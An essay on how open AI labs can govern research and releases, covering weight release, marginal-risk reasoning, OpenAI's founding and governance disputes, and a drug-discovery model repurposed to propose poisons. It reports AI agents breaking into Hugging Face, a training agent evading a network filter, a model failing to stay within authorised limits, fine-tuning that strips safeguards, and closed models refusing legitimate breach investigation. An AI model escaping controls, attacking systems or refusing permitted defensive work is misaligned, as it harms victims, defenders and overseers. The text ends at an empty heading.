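# How an open AI lab can keep its research and released models from being turned to harm

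## Open labs, kinds of release, and how research turns harmful

An open AI lab is a research organisation that by default publishes some or all of its methods, code, data and model weights so that others can check, use and build on its work. Some open labs are non-profit institutes, such as Ai2 in Seattle, and others are companies, such as DeepSeek and Z.ai in China, whose models are among the most capable that anyone can download. An open lab faces two problems. Its research may take a dangerous direction, meaning one whose results would mainly or readily serve serious harm, whether or not anyone intends it. Outsiders may also use what it has released for purposes it never intended. Closed labs face both problems too, but they have more ways to respond because their models stay on computers they control.

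### What a lab can publish

A modern AI model is a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training sets the weights by repeatedly running examples through the model, measuring how far the output misses the target, and shifting each weight slightly to reduce the error. For the largest models this takes thousands of specialised chips and months of work. Anyone who has the finished weights can run the model without repeating that training. They can also fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller dataset to change what it does. A hospital might fine-tune a general model on old discharge letters so that it drafts new ones in the house style. Fine-tuning can also remove a model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests.

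A lab can publish a paper describing its method, and it can release the code that implements the method, the training data, or the model's weights. It can also offer a hosted service, in which the model stays on the lab's servers and users send requests to it. Ai2 publishes nearly everything. Its *Open research is the key to unlocking safer AI* (2024) lists the data, training code, logs, and checkpoints (snapshots of the weights saved during training) that accompany its language model, OLMo.

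Most releases are much less open than that. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, whether or not its data and training code are public. "Open source" is a stricter term, since the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition, also requires a description of how the data was put together. Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, counted 16 notable open releases in September 2026 and found that none included one, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind frontier US*. The missing data matters less for misuse than for science. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, treat access to the weights as the key to repurposing a model.

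### Three routes to harm

A lab's research can drift toward harm on its own, or a funder can steer it there. For example, a group might study how chatbots could talk people out of conspiracy theories. It scores each version by how many minds the chatbot changes, and the score rises with each paper. A sponsor then asks for a version that works on undecided voters. After three years the group has a general tool for political persuasion, though nobody decided to build one. Internal review is meant to catch this kind of drift. Ai2 has a Safety Committee and a Safety Review Board that examine the institute's research, though its announcement doesn't mention any project that either body has changed or stopped.

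A beneficial project can also have a harmful by-product. For example, a published software fix shows where the flaw was. An October 2026 study by Ament, Edelman and colleagues, listed in *Open-weight models*, a collection by the AI research organisation Epoch AI, tested whether such fixes could be exploited. It found that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from Z.ai, could turn Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users into working attacks for six releases of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were written to protect users, but they were dual-use, meaning that the knowledge in them served both beneficial and harmful ends.

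Repurposing happens when outsiders use or modify a lab's released work for an end the lab did not intend. The best-documented case involves image generators. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) found that modified open-weight image models had become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that people have also fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

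A lab can act against drift and harmful by-products before it publishes anything. Repurposing mostly happens after publication, when the lab's options depend on what it published.

### Which controls survive a release

The operator of a hosted service has five main controls. It can watch for suspicious use, ban users, patch the model, withdraw it, and run outside filters, which are separate programs that check requests before they reach the model and answers before they reach the user. Few of these controls are available with any other kind of release.

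| What the lab publishes | Monitor users | Ban a user | Patch a flaw | Withdraw | Outside filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted service | Yes | Yes | Yes, for everyone at once | Yes | Yes |
| Weights | No | No | Only for users who install the new version | No, copies keep working | Only if the user leaves them on |
| Code | No | No | Only for users who install the new version | No, copies keep working | Only if the user leaves them on |
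| Training data | No | No | Only for users who switch to the corrected set | No, copies remain | Not applicable |
| Paper | No | No | A correction notice | A retraction, but readers keep the knowledge | Not applicable |

A lab that publishes all of these has no more control than the weights row allows, however carefully it runs its own service.

A lab cannot recall released weights, because anyone with the file, freely available software and suitable chips can run them without asking or notifying the lab. The lab can delete its download page, but every existing copy still works and can be passed on. Releasing a new version does not solve the problem either. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, point out that a developer cannot make anyone install a patch, and that people who want to exploit a flaw have every reason to keep the old version.

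Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the earlier version. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that users were downloading more than three million times a month.

Developers train models to decline harmful requests, and the released weights retain that training, but it offers weak protection once other people have the file. For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the hacking ability of two leading open-weight models and found that their safeguards did little to hinder the tests. The US standards agency NIST (2026) judged that one of them, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, may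 resist manipulative prompts better than other Chinese open-weight models, but added that users who run such a model themselves can still bypass its safeguards.

Releasing a model's weights is irreversible, but most people can't run the largest models themselves. The weights of Kimi K3, a 2026 model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, take up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's recommended set-up for running it has 64 or more AI chips. Most people who want to use such a model must rent it from a hosting company, which can monitor use, ban users and withdraw the model much as a closed lab can. This restrains casual misusers far more than states or well-funded criminal groups, and the restraint weakens as smaller models improve. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware matched the performance of the frontier (the most capable models of the day) within a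 year or less.

### Weighing a release

A lab cannot take back weights once it has released them, so it has to assess them beforehand. The usual test compares the expected benefit of a release with its marginal risk, the harm it adds beyond what existing models and other tools already make possible. If *B* is the benefit, *p* the chance that the model has a serious hazard, and *H* the added harm if it does, the net value is *B* − *p* × *H*.

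Suppose a hypothetical lab has a finished model. Releasing it immediately would bring 10 units of benefit, with a 10% chance of a hazard that does 80 units of harm. The expected net gain is 10 − 0.10 × 80 = 2. The lab could instead use a staged release, widening access in steps and gathering evidence at each step before the next, as OpenAI did with GPT-2 in 2019. Delay and the chance of having to stop reduce the average benefit to 7, but the lab's tests catch the hazard three times in four, so the chance that it goes undetected is 2.5%. The expected net gain is 7 − 0.025 × 80 = 5, which makes staged release the better choice.

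That answer depends on the assumed size of the harm. Staging gives up 3 units of benefit and removes 7.5 percentage points of risk, so it is worthwhile only if the harm would exceed 40 units. If the lab instead offers the same model as a hosted service and can switch it off after 20 units of damage, immediate release is worth 8 units and staging 6.5, so the lab should release at once. The main reason to test first is that nobody can switch off published weights.

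The same reversal follows if attackers could already do 60 of the 80 units of damage with existing tools, because the release then adds only 20. Much of the argument over open releases is therefore about the baseline. Closed models of equal ability are a poor baseline because their operators can monitor use and ban users, so a lab that counts them as "already available" will make its own release look safer than it is. Older open-weight models are a fairer comparison, although a series of releases that each add a little harm can add a lot in total.

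The probability of a hazard is even harder to estimate. With the invented figures, a staged release is worthwhile only if that probability exceeds 5%, so labs that estimate 4% and 6% should make opposite choices. No current method can distinguish those probabilities for a rare catastrophe. Seger and colleagues ask developers to at least assess the model as an attacker might fine-tune it. They conclude that some highly capable models will be too risky to open, at least at first.

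### What openness gives

Open release has substantial benefits, including for safety. Ai2 argues that researchers who can only query a closed model will never find out what information it contains or how its training data shaped an answer, and that fixes made from outside correct only one narrow behaviour at a time. There is good evidence that openness helps safety research more broadly. Casper and colleagues credit the release of DeepSeek's R1 model with making independent safety research possible on a system close to the frontier. AISI, whose job is to look for danger, says some of its own research needs access to weights. Seger and colleagues argue, however, that labs could give approved researchers deeper access without publishing anything. That would be enough for many studies, but the lab would choose who examines its models.

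Openness also brings competition. Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle* reports Mozilla's estimate that the price of performance comparable to GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, fell in three years from about $20 to $0.40 per million tokens, the small units of text that models process. Mozilla attributes much of the fall to open models. It advocates for them, and cheaper computing would have lowered prices anyway, but it is hard to doubt that open models helped lower them.

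Open models also give organisations local control. An organisation that runs a model on its own machines sends no data to the developer, and AISI notes that the developer cannot later alter or retire that model. But the organisation must handle the security, updates and legal compliance that a provider would otherwise take care of. Seger and colleagues count the wider political version of local control, keeping control over AI out of a few companies' hands, among the main arguments for openness.

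The most disputed point is whether openness helps defenders more than attackers. In ordinary software it generally has, because many people can look for flaws and repairs spread quickly. Seger and colleagues expect attackers to benefit more as models grow more capable, because flaws in a model are slow and expensive to study, and repairs are rarely simple and may never reach the copies in use. A recent case supports the other side, though one successful defence can't settle the question. When OpenAI's AI agents broke into the model-hosting company Hugging Face in July 2026, the company used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 to defend itself, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Hugging Face's chief, Clem Delangue, argues that systems which stop one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of the risk-assessment group SaferAI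 calls that overstated, because a ransomware crew can change tactics within a week, which is faster than a hospital can adapt.

### How far open models trail closed ones

The stakes depend on how close open models come to the frontier, and most estimates from 2026 put the leading ones four to eight months behind. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January on its capabilities index, which combines many tests into one score. In October 2025 it had estimated three months. Mozilla estimated about 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks that models can complete. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports the longest estimate, which comes from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and is based on a model it tested in April.

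The choice of test explains part of the spread. *How far behind are open models* compares public benchmarks with private ones and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It adds that tests may also overstate the gap, because testers often rent open models from outside hosts whose versions may perform worse than the original.

Hacking ability matters most for near-term misuse. In July 2026, AISI found that open models lagged closed ones in this ability by four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Epoch AI put the lag at six to seven months in October. The next jump may take longer to spread. In April 2026, two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest advances in hacking that AISI had seen. When UK AISI / CAISI (2026) jointly tested Kimi K3 that summer, it performed significantly below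 the newest closed models.

For most people who run open models, the gap is larger than any of these numbers, which describe the biggest open models on rented hardware. In Mozilla's comparison, the best open model that fits on one server scores 10 points below the top, and the best that fits on a single chip scores 23 points below. AISI regards the months of lag as time for defenders to repair their systems before comparable abilities become available without a closed lab's controls.

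## OpenAI's founding plan and the limits on its own research

Elon Musk, Sam Altman and other technology investors and researchers founded OpenAI as a non-profit in December 2015, with $1 billion in promised funding. They feared that one large company might monopolise advanced AI. They wanted AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely", in the words of a founding statement quoted in MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015). The word "safely" left the lab free to withhold some of its work, and interviewers soon asked what it might withhold.

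In *Inside OpenAI*, Shelly Fan (2015) asked Andrej Karpathy, one of the lab's first researchers, what it would do with an algorithm that could lead to superintelligence, or AI far more capable than any human. Karpathy compared it to CRISPR, a gene-editing technique that could do great good or great harm and whose ethics had recently been the subject of a conference in Washington. "We'd have to talk about it," he said. He explained that OpenAI would share its work by default but was not obliged to share everything, and in that sense he thought its name was a misnomer. He opposed top-down restraints on AI research, at least for now, and mentioned that the lab was not yet working on AI safety. His answer left open who would take part in the discussion, what would trigger it and whether anyone could overrule the researchers.

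Altman told the journalist Steven Levy that everyone would be able to use whatever the lab developed, and Levy asked him and Musk whether that would empower "Dr. Evil". The interview first ran in the online magazine Backchannel, and Gizmodo's *Musk’s Plan to Save the World From Advanced AI* printed Altman's reply. Altman said that most people are good and together contain the bad ones, and that many AIs would stop the occasional bad actor in the same way. He was more afraid of a single AI with a huge lead over everything else, because nothing could counteract it if it malfunctioned or if Dr. Evil got hold of it.

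### The founding argument

Altman's reply depends on three premises: most users are benign, wide access spreads power evenly, and defence keeps pace with attack. Karpathy's case for open research adds a fourth, that outsiders can see where a lab is heading. Two early critics, the blogger Scott Alexander and the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, examined the argument closely. Alexander published *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) within a week of OpenAI's launch, and Bostrom followed with *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017).

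### Most users are benign

This premise is true of almost any general tool. But the argument also depends on the benign majority being able to stop everyone else, and Alexander doubted that it could. He worried less about Dr. Evil than about Dr. Amoral, who only wants to finish first. He imagined Dr. Amoral racing against Dr. Good, who tests a powerful AI until he is confident that it is safe. Dr. Amoral already gains an advantage by skipping the tests. If Dr. Good also publishes his discoveries, Dr. Amoral can download them and switch on the finished system while Dr. Good is still testing. The most careless group with enough computers then sets the pace for everyone, even if it intends no harm.

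Alexander considered this most dangerous in a "hard takeoff", a jump from weak AI to far-superhuman AI within about a month. If AI improved slowly and stayed easy to control, he accepted that OpenAI's plan made much more sense. He objected because nobody knew which would happen.

Bostrom makes a related point about the number of groups that have a dangerous technology. Suppose engineering a destructive microbe becomes cheap while protection against it stays very expensive. Each additional group with the technology makes a release more likely, whether by accident, through blackmail or in war, and one group can cause a disaster even if all the others behave perfectly. If each of *N* independent groups has a probability *q* of causing a release, the probability of at least one release is 1 − (1 − *q*)ᴺ. With *q* at one in 10,000, the risk is about 1% for a hundred groups and about 63% for 10,000.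 These figures are invented, and real groups are not independent because they influence one another.

*A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, an early reply to Alexander, argued that only a few institutions would have enough computing power to build human-level AI, so governments could detect a secret project and stop it. The prediction about computing power has held up well, but this safeguard only works against people who want to build a more advanced system. Someone who fine-tunes a small downloaded model needs little equipment, which makes them hard for a government to detect.

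### Access spreads power

Musk told Levy that if everyone had AI powers, no small group could have an "AI superpower". Bostrom agrees that openness makes a monopoly by one developer less likely, but he doubts it would make power equal. Once everyone has the same algorithms, whoever has the most computing power and data has the advantage, so influence would tend to go to those who are already wealthy. He also describes an exception in which computers are plentiful and only one idea is missing, so a small group could combine that idea with the openly shared ones and overtake everyone else.

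In a July 2017 email, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder who led much of OpenAI's research, estimated that Google's main AI group had about 100,000 graphics processors, the chips used to train AI models. OpenAI had 600 and wanted 5,000. OpenAI (2024) released the email in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*, as part of its legal dispute with Musk. If OpenAI published a new algorithm, both labs could use it, but only Google could run it at the larger scale. Publishing trained weights narrows this gap more than publishing an algorithm, because the recipient doesn't have to pay for the training.

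Computing power also led Alexander to revise part of his objection. In *Open Questions On Open Weights* (August 2026), he writes that he and other critics had expected advanced AI to take the form of algorithms that could leak and let anyone who obtained them become a frontier lab. Instead, people who download an open-weight model can use it but can't improve on it, he writes. He now calls himself neutral on open weights. He also takes their benefits more seriously than he did in 2015, when he compared an AI monopoly to Microsoft's hold on computing and expected competitors or governments to deal with it. He now thinks open weights could help determine whether people own the AI they rely on or depend on a few companies for it.

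The revision is convincing about the race between Dr. Good and Dr. Amoral but less so about misuse, because a user who can't build a better model can still fine-tune away an existing model's refusals. Alexander acknowledges this and expects criminals to retrain open models for hacking.

OpenAI still argues that spreading power makes the world safer. Euronews (2026) reports that Altman compared advanced AI to a "ring of power" that makes people behave badly, and proposed sharing the technology so that nobody holds the ring. The company has changed how it shares the technology, though. In 2015 Altman described software that anyone could take and repurpose. In a later letter on its restructuring, OpenAI said it aimed to make its "services broadly available to all of humanity", and those services mostly run on computers it controls. It has also released some open-weight models, and in July 2026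 it signed an industry letter supporting such models. But people can use its main service only on OpenAI's terms, which protects less against concentrated power than the approach the founders first described.

### Defence keeps pace with attack

Altman's many AIs can contain the bad actor only if stopping an attack is about as easy as launching one. Bostrom gives reasons to doubt this. Biology, hacking or drone warfare might favour the attacker, and a world with many independent powers would then have no reliable way to prevent the worst attacks. The AIs might also fail together, because systems that different groups build from the same published code may share the same flaw. Openness makes that kind of copying more likely. Automated systems can also set one another off, as trading programs did in the Flash Crash of 2010, when US share prices plunged and recovered within minutes.

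The best evidence for Altman's position comes from the Hugging Face breach of July 2026. Closed models refused to help Hugging Face's staff investigate it, so the staff used open-weight models instead. Investigators have to examine attack code and retrace an intruder's steps, and a model trained to refuse hacking requests may not be able to tell their requests from an intruder's. A company that runs its own model can decide for itself whether such requests are legitimate.

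This case shows that defenders sometimes need open models. It is weaker evidence that defence keeps pace with attack, because the investigation began after the agents had got in, and Hugging Face has far more AI expertise than most potential victims. The attackers were also a closed lab's agents, so the case can't show how well defenders would do if criminals used the same open models against them.

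Alexander has a different reason for not wanting to ban open weights yet. He estimates that the best closed models are about six months ahead of open ones, which gives their owners time to discover a danger and prepare. He also expects smaller disasters to come before larger ones. Criminals with open models might do billions of dollars of damage, but governments would step in long before the internet collapsed. He points out that the median non-state biological incident in Wikipedia's list killed no one. AI would make such attacks twice as effective before it made them a thousand times as effective, so he expects a small attack to provoke a ban before a large one becomes possible.

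He acknowledges the main weakness, which is that biological attacks are so rare, and AI is improving so quickly, that a small attack may not come before a large one. A ban after the first attack would also not reach the copies people had already downloaded, so it would come too late if the model used in that attack were capable of a much worse one.

### Outsiders can see where the lab is heading

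Karpathy thought it safer for many experts to know about the field's work than for companies to keep their results to themselves. Bostrom largely agrees. He suggests that developers deceive themselves more easily about safety than about performance, because safety problems may take longer to notice than poor performance. Outsiders can correct that bias, and they may care more about the public interest than the developer does.

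Bostrom separates openness about a lab's plans, goals and safety methods, which provides most of the oversight, from openness about its code. Sharing code makes the race between developers closer, so a lab that needs six months to make its system safe may have to give up its lead. He therefore favours letting outsiders supervise a lab's plans and contribute to its safety work, without necessarily giving them everything needed to rebuild the system.

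OpenAI did roughly the reverse in its first years, publishing much of its research while keeping an important part of its plan private. On 2 January 2016 an acquaintance sent Musk a link to Alexander's essay and asked for his counter-arguments. Musk forwarded the message to his colleagues, and Sutskever replied that morning. He accepted the essay's reasoning that if a hard takeoff occurred and safe AI were harder to build than unsafe AI, open-sourcing everything would help an unscrupulous group with enormous computing power build the unsafe kind. As the lab came closer to building AI, he wrote, it would "make sense to start being less open". He took the "Open" in the name to mean that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and thought it was fine not to share the science. He added that sharing everything was still the right strategy in the short term, and possibly the medium term,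 because it helped with recruitment, and Musk answered "Yup" to the email.

There is a good case for this strategy. Bostrom notes that a lab which starts open and closes later could gain the early benefits of openness and avoid its late dangers, since rivals would probably have learned most of the early results anyway. But he adds that a lab which can close at any time has made no credible promise to share advanced AI, and that promise was one of the main attractions of an open lab. The plan also undermined the argument from visibility. Karpathy had said publicly that OpenAI might withhold something dangerous, but the fuller plan, including the role of recruitment, stayed private for eight years, until OpenAI published the email in March 2024. During that time, people who read its papers could follow its research but didn't know under what conditions it expected to stop sharing.

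### Who could stop the lab

If outsiders couldn't see the plan, someone inside the lab needed the power to stop it. Three weeks before the launch, Altman had proposed a rule for this in an email to Musk, which OpenAI later published. The bylaws would require the board's consent before the lab released any technology that might endanger humanity, and researchers' contracts would refer to the rule. This was much more definite than Karpathy's promise to talk, but it applied only to release, so researchers could have built the dangerous system without asking anyone. The proposed board consisted of Altman, Musk, Sutskever and two outsiders whom the board would elect, so the lab's leaders would largely have judged their own work.

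The founders relied more on the non-profit structure. A non-profit's directors must pursue its charitable purpose rather than a return for shareholders, and a state attorney general can take them to court if they don't. Karpathy told Fan that the structure would keep the lab's incentives in line with the public good. The structure also made it hard to raise money. By 2017 OpenAI's leaders had concluded that they would need billions of dollars for computing, and they began negotiating with Musk over a for-profit company.

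According to OpenAI, which was defending itself against Musk's lawsuit when it published this account, Musk demanded a majority of the shares, absolute control and the post of chief executive. In September 2017 Sutskever and Greg Brockman, another co-founder, warned him that the proposed structure could give him sole control of artificial general intelligence (AGI), OpenAI's term for highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The founders had created the lab less than two years earlier to prevent any one party from controlling such a system. The talks collapsed, and Musk resigned as co-chair in February 2018. In 2019 OpenAI set up a company, controlled by the non-profit, that could pay investors a limited return.

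In April 2018 OpenAI published its principles in a Charter. It predicted that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing" while sharing research on safety, policy and standards would become more important. Sutskever had said much the same privately, and more strongly, two years earlier. OpenAI first acted on this prediction in 2019, when it delayed the full release of its language model GPT-2.

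The Charter, as quoted by Index.vn, also included an unusual promise that OpenAI would stop competing with and start assisting any project that shared its values, took safety seriously and came close to building AGI first. The promise addressed Bostrom's worry about the race, because a leading project can slow down for safety work with less risk of being overtaken if its closest rival has withdrawn. The Charter suggested that a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. But OpenAI would judge whether a rival was close, careful and well intentioned enough, and no outsider could invoke the promise on the rival's behalf.

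In November 2023, the non-profit's board dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. According to Fortune (2025), Sutskever, then a director, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, apparently moved too slowly to secure their position and win over key executives. Most of the staff threatened to leave. Altman was back within a week, and OpenAI soon replaced almost the entire board. Sutskever and Murati both left within a year.

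The directors had the legal right to dismiss the chief executive, but if they had held firm, they might have been left in charge of a lab without researchers. This shows that a board's legal authority may be of little use when the people who do the work oppose it. The dispute was about trust in Altman, however, so it can't show what would happen if a board vetoed a particular experiment or release.

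OpenAI restructured again in 2025, once more because it needed money. It turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must consider a stated public purpose as well as its shareholders. Sutskever had guessed in 2017 that AGI would need less than $10 billion of hardware, but OpenAI's letter on the restructuring put the cost of serving everyone at hundreds of billions of dollars and possibly trillions. Opponents of the change argued in Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* that non-profit control carried a legally enforceable duty to put the public's interests above those of investors.

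The opponents won some concessions. In a comparison published in November 2025, Not For Private Gain found that the final arrangement kept a board with an independent majority, the Charter and the Charter's promise to assist a rival. Attorneys general retained oversight of the non-profit's remaining powers and of 20 requirements attached to the deal. But the comparison also found that the non-profit would no longer govern AGI once OpenAI had developed it, which was when the founders had thought control mattered most.

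Euronews reported in April 2026 that a new version of OpenAI's principles no longer included one of the surviving promises, to stop competing and assist another project. OpenAI said it would be transparent about when, how and why its principles changed, but this gives outsiders no power to refuse a change. OpenAI had also changed its mission statement repeatedly. Willison traced the changes through its tax filings and found that the 2016 version, which OpenAI rewrote in 2018, included a wish to "openly share our plans and capabilities". The management scholar Alnoor Ebrahim told Fortune (2026) that the missions of the non-profit and the company no longer mention safety explicitly, which will make it hard to hold either board accountable for it.

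Musk sued OpenAI and Altman in 2024 to enforce the original plan, claiming that they had abandoned the lab's founding mission. OpenAI replied that he had wanted a for-profit company himself, had registered one for the purpose in September 2017, and was now running a competitor, xAI. In March 2025 a federal judge in California refused to block the restructuring before trial, and OpenAI completed it that October. The dispute made many of the founders' emails public, including Sutskever's. They revealed a good deal about how the lab had made its decisions, but years too late for anyone to use that information to influence them.

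### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI paused some of its own work in 2026 after its agents attacked Hugging Face. According to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company announced in August a two-week pause in deployment-focused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for completing tasks. OpenAI also put its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Less than a week after that run resumed, it began releasing its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra.

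A broader pause followed in September. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) traces it to 20 September, when an agent in training got around a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot. The Associated Press instead connected the pause with agents that had probed US government websites during the summer. OpenAI stopped the affected run and said it would pause all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models. It then shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra planned for October. According to Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

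These decisions are the clearest evidence that a leading lab can interrupt its own research. Bostrom had feared that close competition would make such pauses impossible, but OpenAI paused several times while its rivals kept working. However, the August pause lasted two weeks, far less than the six months in Bostrom's example. OpenAI also chose the timing and length itself, and the first pause came only after its agents had broken into another company.

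The pauses worked as far as they did because OpenAI still held the weights. Nobody else could continue a training run that OpenAI stopped, and OpenAI could cancel a release without having to recover any copies. If an open lab has already published its code and a recent checkpoint, anyone with enough chips can continue the training after the lab stops.

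## A drug-discovery model turned toward poisons, and ethics review before research starts

OpenAI's pauses in 2026 interrupted work already under way. A lab can also review a project before it starts, when the design is easy to change and there are no results to leak. Medical researchers have long needed approval before they experiment on people, but most AI researchers have never faced a comparable check. An experiment at a small drug company shows why such a check might help and why it could easily miss the most worrying work.

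### Forty thousand candidate poisons

Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a company in Raleigh, North Carolina, uses AI to search for drugs for rare and infectious diseases. In 2020 the organisers of a Swiss conference on chemical and biological weapons invited it to speak about how people might misuse software like its own, according to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*.

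That software generates new molecules and predicts their effects in the body. It normally avoids molecules that look toxic. For the talk, Sean Ekins, the chief executive, and Fabio Urbina, a senior scientist, set it to favor them instead. In less than six hours it generated about 40,000 candidates. They included known chemical weapons and many new molecules, some of which the software scored as more toxic than an existing weapon.

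The result made both men uneasy, and they wondered whether they had crossed an ethical line just by running the program. They decided not to narrow down the list or test anything on it. Paul Root Wolpe, a bioethicist at Emory University, told Scientific American that they were right to stop once they could show that the threat existed. *Five Things Not to Do When Discovering a Biosecurity Vulnerability* likewise advises people who find weaknesses in the screening of DNA orders to take as few steps as possible toward a real hazard.

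Ekins and Urbina published a commentary on the experiment in Nature Machine Intelligence in 2022, with two co-authors who specialise in security and weapons control. They left details of the method out of the article but let its peer reviewers see them. They also briefed the White House science office.

### What a predicted molecule proves

The experiment shows that people who already have the software and the skills can search for toxic molecules quickly and cheaply. It doesn't show that anyone could build a weapon from the results. The team didn't make any of the molecules or check whether a chemist could. Any of them might be impossible to produce, or much less toxic than the software predicted.

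von Csefalvay (2022), in *A different shade of grey*, notes that drug developers meet this problem all the time, because many promising candidates fail in trials or cost too much to make. He also argues that specialists already knew such software could work in either direction, and that there is little demand for new chemical weapons when the known ones are lethal enough. On that view the marginal risk is close to zero. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who teaches in George Mason University's biodefence programme, told Scientific American that in past weapons programmes, things that seemed possible in theory often proved impossible in practice. Elana Fertig of Johns Hopkins University replied that generating candidates so easily could still speed up the process.

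The sceptics' argument is persuasive for this particular list but less so for the future, because it depends on the later steps staying difficult, and chemists have good medical reasons to make those steps easier.

### A harmful direction without a new project

The experiment shows more about how a lab should govern itself than about chemical weapons. The company didn't need a new research programme, team or grant. "It wasn't any different from something we had done before," Urbina said. He and his colleagues had been predicting toxicity to keep it out of medicines, and each improvement in those predictions would also make a search for poisons more accurate.

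The team admitted that it had never considered misuse until a conference invited it to, even though some of its projects involved Ebola and nerve toxins. Its members worked mostly on computers and had vaguely associated such dangers with laboratories that handle germs and chemicals.

Their recommendations mostly concern access. They suggested waiting lists so that developers could vet people before giving them easily misused models, data or code. They also favoured offering drug-discovery models as hosted services, which would let the developer limit what each user generates and how much. Von Csefalvay also quotes proposals for a hotline to report people who develop toxic molecules and for more ethics training, especially for computing students.

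Collaborations Pharmaceuticals can restrict its software because it never released it. An open lab gives up most of those controls when it publishes its code and weights, so it has more reason to think about misuse at the start. Of these measures, only the training might have led the company's own scientists to think about misuse earlier.

### How Stanford ties review to grants

Stanford University puts the question to researchers before they receive any money. In *ESR*, Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021) describe the first year of its Ethics and Society Review process, which they designed and ran. American universities already had institutional review boards, which protect people who take part in experiments. But under federal rules, those boards should not consider the long-range effects of applying new knowledge, and many of them decline to review AI research that has no human participants,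 such as the search for toxic molecules.

Stanford's AI institute does not release a grant until the project has completed an ethics review. Researchers attach a statement of at least a page to their application, describing the main risks to society, to groups within it and to the wider world. They then set out principles that anyone in their field should follow to reduce those risks, and explain how their own design applies them. The institute also tells them to consider what happens when someone else builds on the work or an outside company copies it. The organisers began requiring specific safeguards because early applicants tended to name a risk and then argue that it was unlikely.

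The institute first judges the applications on scientific merit and sends the panel the ones it wants to fund. At least two professors read each one, one from the project's broad field and one with a different perspective. They score their concern from one to five and write comments, and the applicants see only the comments. The panel then meets to discuss the most worrying proposals. It clears some immediately and asks the remaining applicants to respond, by email or in a meeting, until it is satisfied with their plans. As a last resort it can recommend against funding, but the institute makes the final decision.

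In the first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals. It sent back all six applications for large grants and 10 of the 35 for smaller seed grants, or 39% overall. Three of the seed projects needed more than one round. The panel eventually supported every project, although at least one member had wanted to veto several.

One team planned to build sensors that detect stress at work. It recognised that repressive governments and oppressive employers might use them for surveillance, but it offered little more than a promise to take privacy seriously. The panel asked for specific design features. The researchers explained how they would protect their own data, but not what early steps they would take to address the risks that would arise once a company sold the technology. The panel eventually accepted their promise to describe the privacy features, and explain their importance, in every paper from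 the project. This might influence well-meaning developers, but an employer who wants to monitor staff can read the same papers and build the sensors without the privacy features.

Another team wanted to build models that analyse satellite and other remote images for environmental purposes. The team argued that its work would add little risk because authoritarian governments already had the resources to build such models for surveillance. The panel pointed out that this was an assumption, and that naming a possible misuse does nothing to prevent it. The panel suggested some further work but did not ask the team to reply.

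### Whether the review changed anything

Bernstein and colleagues surveyed the leaders of the 35 seed projects and received answers from 23. All the respondents were willing to go through the review again, and 58% said it had influenced the design of their project, as did 67% of those whom the panel had asked to respond. But in interviews with 16 researchers, only four could name a specific part of their project that they had changed, though one of them was thinking of rebuilding the whole project around privacy. Another researcher had already finished collecting the data that the panel asked about, so it was too late to change anything.

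These results don't establish that the review made research safer. The study didn't compare these projects with similar ones that skipped the review, and researchers answered the survey only afterwards, so we can't tell what they would have done without the review. A third of the projects didn't respond, and a few researchers said they had applied because of the review, so the respondents may have been unusually sympathetic to it. The survey also covered changes to the research rather than harm avoided.

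The panel's comments are better evidence that outsiders notice things researchers miss. On 26 of the 35 seed projects, panellists raised an issue that the applicants had not mentioned. Deliberate misuse came up often. Applicants discussed it in 10 statements, and panellists raised it on eight projects.

It is harder to say whether such a panel would have spotted the danger in a drug-discovery model. The instruction to think about who else might build on the work applies directly to that danger. However, the panel's members came from nine departments, which included medicine and computer science but not chemistry.

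Timing is a bigger problem, because a grant review examines a plan, and the company's plan was to find safer drugs. The search for poisons took one night and used existing software. Stanford's organisers were arranging for researchers to report changes once a year, which might catch gradual drift but would probably come too late for an experiment this short. A lab could reduce this problem by requiring a colleague's agreement whenever someone wants to give an existing model a harmful goal, however small the job.

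### Checks at the point of publication

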